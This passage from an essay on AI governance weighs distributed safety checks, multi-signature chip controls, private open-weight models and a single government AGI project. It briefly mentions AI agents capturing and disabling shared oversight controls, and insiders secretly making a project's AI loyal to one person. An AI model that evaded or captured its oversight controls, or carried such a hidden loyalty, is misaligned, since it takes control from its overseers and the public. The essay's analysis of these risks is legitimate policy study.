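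That should work on officials who lack expertise, but less well on those who classify the evidence, because even the best evaluator can't examine secret material without a security clearance. Leicht recognises this danger and notes that the government already plans to classify its decisions about which models concern national security. Evaluators' access would be more secure if a law guaranteed it before a crisis, though Congress could repeal the law.

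A government takeover would also affect some parts of the system much more than others. Officials could remove METR from a company's offices, but they would have no reason to take germ-killing lamps out of schools or undo repairs to hospital software.

### Capture of the shared controls

A widely distributed system can still depend on a few central controls. Tomašev and colleagues, for example, propose a sandbox for AI agents that needs someone to run a central directory of the agents' identities. They concede that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could capture such controls and then disable them, bypass them or use them as weapons. Whoever captured the directory could shut a competitor out of the market by cancelling its agents' identities.

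One proposal is to have several independent overseers, each able to investigate and intervene. Licensed private auditors and insurers would compete to certify agents, and rules would limit how much computing power and influence any one owner could gather.

Dividing control among several bodies reduces the danger, but the voting rule determines which kind of abuse it prevents. Suppose every body that signs for AI chips has a 10 per cent chance of being captured, independently of the others. Captured bodies might want to keep dangerous hardware running, or to stop everyone's hardware for their own ends. The chances that they could do so against the will of the honest bodies are:

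| Signatures needed each week | Captured bodies can keep chips running | Captured bodies can stop chips |
|---|---|---|
| One, from a single body | 10% | 10% |
| All three, from three bodies | 0.1% | 27% |
| Any two, from three bodies | 2.8% | 2.8% |

Buterin's rule, which requires all three signatures, makes a pause very hard to sabotage but gives each body the power to threaten the whole AI industry. Requiring any two of the three protects fairly well against both abuses.

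These figures are much too optimistic if one government can pressure all three bodies, or if one donor funds all the evaluators. Hashim and colleagues quote an accusation of this kind from Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who in November signed a public statement criticising Anthropic. He said many safety groups had privately agreed with the statement but would not sign it for fear of losing funding or relationships. His claim is weak evidence, because he named none of the groups and has advised Anthropic's competitor xAI, but it describes a plausible way to capture evaluators who are formally independent.

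Competition between auditors can also make matters worse. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. A regulator could assign the auditors instead, but then the regulator would be worth capturing. The remedies that Tomašev and colleagues propose make capture harder but don't prevent it. Capture is a stronger objection to a single regulator, since anyone who captured it would control everything at once.

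### Models on private hardware

These controls may never affect a model that runs on someone's own computer. Bahrad Sokhansanj of Drexel University argued in 2025 that AI policy wrongly assumes AI will keep running in large companies' data centres. He said open-weight models small enough to run on personal computers were only months behind the best commercial ones.

Sokhansanj's remedies include tracking where content comes from, giving users secure computing environments they can adjust, and letting volunteers oversee open-source software. He also wants many overlapping bodies to share in governing AI and the law to protect people who follow suitable standards. These measures would help careful users, but criminals would ignore them.

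A better response is to put checks where someone using a private model has to deal with the outside world. Someone who designs a virus on a laptop still has to get the DNA, and someone who steals money still has to move it. DNA synthesis companies and banks can screen these orders and payments without knowing which AI was involved. Hacking is harder to stop this way because an attacker doesn't need the victim's permission to connect. Only patched software and well-protected networks help against it.

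Leicht also suggests researching ways to remove dangerous abilities from open-weight models so that nobody could easily train them back in. He does not claim that this works.

No distributed system will cover every model, but one could still be useful because the most capable models still appear first in large data centres, where evaluators can give early warning of a dangerous ability. Putting a government in charge of frontier development wouldn't close the gap in coverage either, since the government couldn't recall the copies that people already have.

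### A single government-led project

Some people would replace the competing companies with one public project. The journalist Spencer Ackerman argued for this in October 2026 in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*. According to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*, OpenAI's Sam Altman had said in the spring that it might be better for a government to build AGI, though he thought this unlikely on the current path. Kalash (2026) argues in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that governments are already gradually nationalising AI through shareholdings, subsidies and export controls.

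Speed is the best argument for a single project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) explains that a president might be able to create one without a new law. Under the Defense Production Act, a president can compel companies to accept defence contracts and can control the distribution of essential supplies. He could reserve AI chips for the project, which would in effect ban frontier training everywhere else in the country. It is disputed whether he could do this without the support of Congress or the courts.

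Once the project existed, its leaders could stop all American frontier training with one order. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying a system that American intelligence agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president. In its first year, that system cut the time for a warning to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Any arrangement among five companies and a dozen evaluators would probably be slower.

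Being able to stop quickly helps only if the project's leaders are willing to stop. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson point out that pooling America's chips would probably speed up its AI development, while bureaucracy and fewer competing ideas would slow it. A longer lead over China would leave more time for caution. But China might respond by pooling its own chips, and officials who created the project to beat China would find it hard to justify a halt.

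The best argument against a single AI project is that it could enable abuse of power. Competing companies employ experts who can recognise and expose one another's misconduct, and they have to sell their models to the public to survive. Hadshar and Davidson fear that insiders in a single project could secretly make its AI loyal to one person, and that few outsiders could detect it. The project's leaders could promise to sell access widely and submit to checks, but they could break those promises without losing customers to a competitor.

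Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether to centralise, but proposes that a centralised project have a board of technical experts with binding power over new training runs. Congress would have to give the board that power, so creating the project by presidential order, the quickest way, would leave out one of its most important safeguards.

The remaining issue is whether the project would be a single point of failure. Having several companies makes theft more likely, because thieves need to succeed only once. If each of five companies has a 10 per cent chance of losing its best model to thieves in a year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. A single project would be a more tempting target, but even if its risk were 25 per cent, it would be safer than the five companies. If the government helped the companies cut their risk to 4 per cent each, their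 combined risk would fall to about 18 per cent, which is lower than the project's.

Several teams are more likely than one to notice a dangerous fault, because only one of them has to succeed. If each team has a 40 per cent chance of finding the fault, and the teams work independently, there is a 92 per cent chance that at least one of five will find it. All these figures are invented, and evaluators who use the same methods will miss the same things. Still, a project that kept outsiders away would have nobody to correct its mistakes.

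Hadshar and Davidson conclude, though they are very unsure, that a single project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. Their conclusion relies partly on the hope that regulation could restrain competing companies. Congress has passed no such regulation since they published, which weakens their case for several companies. Even *ai centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay against concentrated power, concedes that decentralised development may make it harder to agree on high safety standards.

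Distributed safety infrastructure is partly an attempt to solve that problem by applying common tests to companies that stay separate. Unless a law gives someone the power to order an immediate halt, it can't match a single project's ability to stop work at once. A government could create a single project and still admit outside evaluators, which would preserve some advantages of both.

### The shift toward decentralised proposals

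Before the events of 2026, Leicht's *The New AI Policy Frontier* described how some thinkers were moving away from central control. Early AI policy thinkers imagined a few very powerful systems, supervised by their developers and governments, and tried to make those systems safe. Newer proposals are meant to spread the power that AI brings. For example, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine want AI that makes people better at their work instead of replacing them. Other writers want to prepare for AI's economic effects or give citizens more influence over public institutions.

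This goes well beyond distributing safety checks. A worker with a helpful AI assistant has more economic power but is no better able to test a frontier model. Leicht accepts that none of these ideas is a plan for preventing a catastrophe, as reliably safe AI would be. He supports them anyway, because people who keep their economic and political power will be better placed to respond to a disaster.

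He has serious doubts about the politics. Companies will leave people out of the work as soon as AI does it better alone. In chess, human help soon stopped improving the best programs. The public may not be grateful. Some workers would rather have a protected job or a regular payment than work beside a machine that keeps overtaking them.

Governments are the hardest to persuade. Leicht thinks they usually allow a technology to decentralise only when they fail to see its importance in time. The United States, for example, gave up control over how the internet is run, then tried to regain some of it, mostly without success. AI is already fairly centralised, and governments know it matters. They will also ask what happens if a rival country centralises its AI and wins. Leicht suggests separating civilian from military AI so that only military AI stays under central control, but he suspects the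 same abilities will be useful for both.

Safety checks avoid some of these difficulties. An evaluator doesn't have to take part in every task an AI performs, so the checks cost a business much less. Officials who receive an evaluator's reports gain information without giving up any authority. Leicht's warning about governments applies most strongly to Buterin's signatures, which would require every country to give up some control over its own chips.

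Leicht also advises supporters of decentralisation to prove their ideas in small experiments, because policymakers have few precedents to reassure them. METR's work inside Anthropic is one such experiment.
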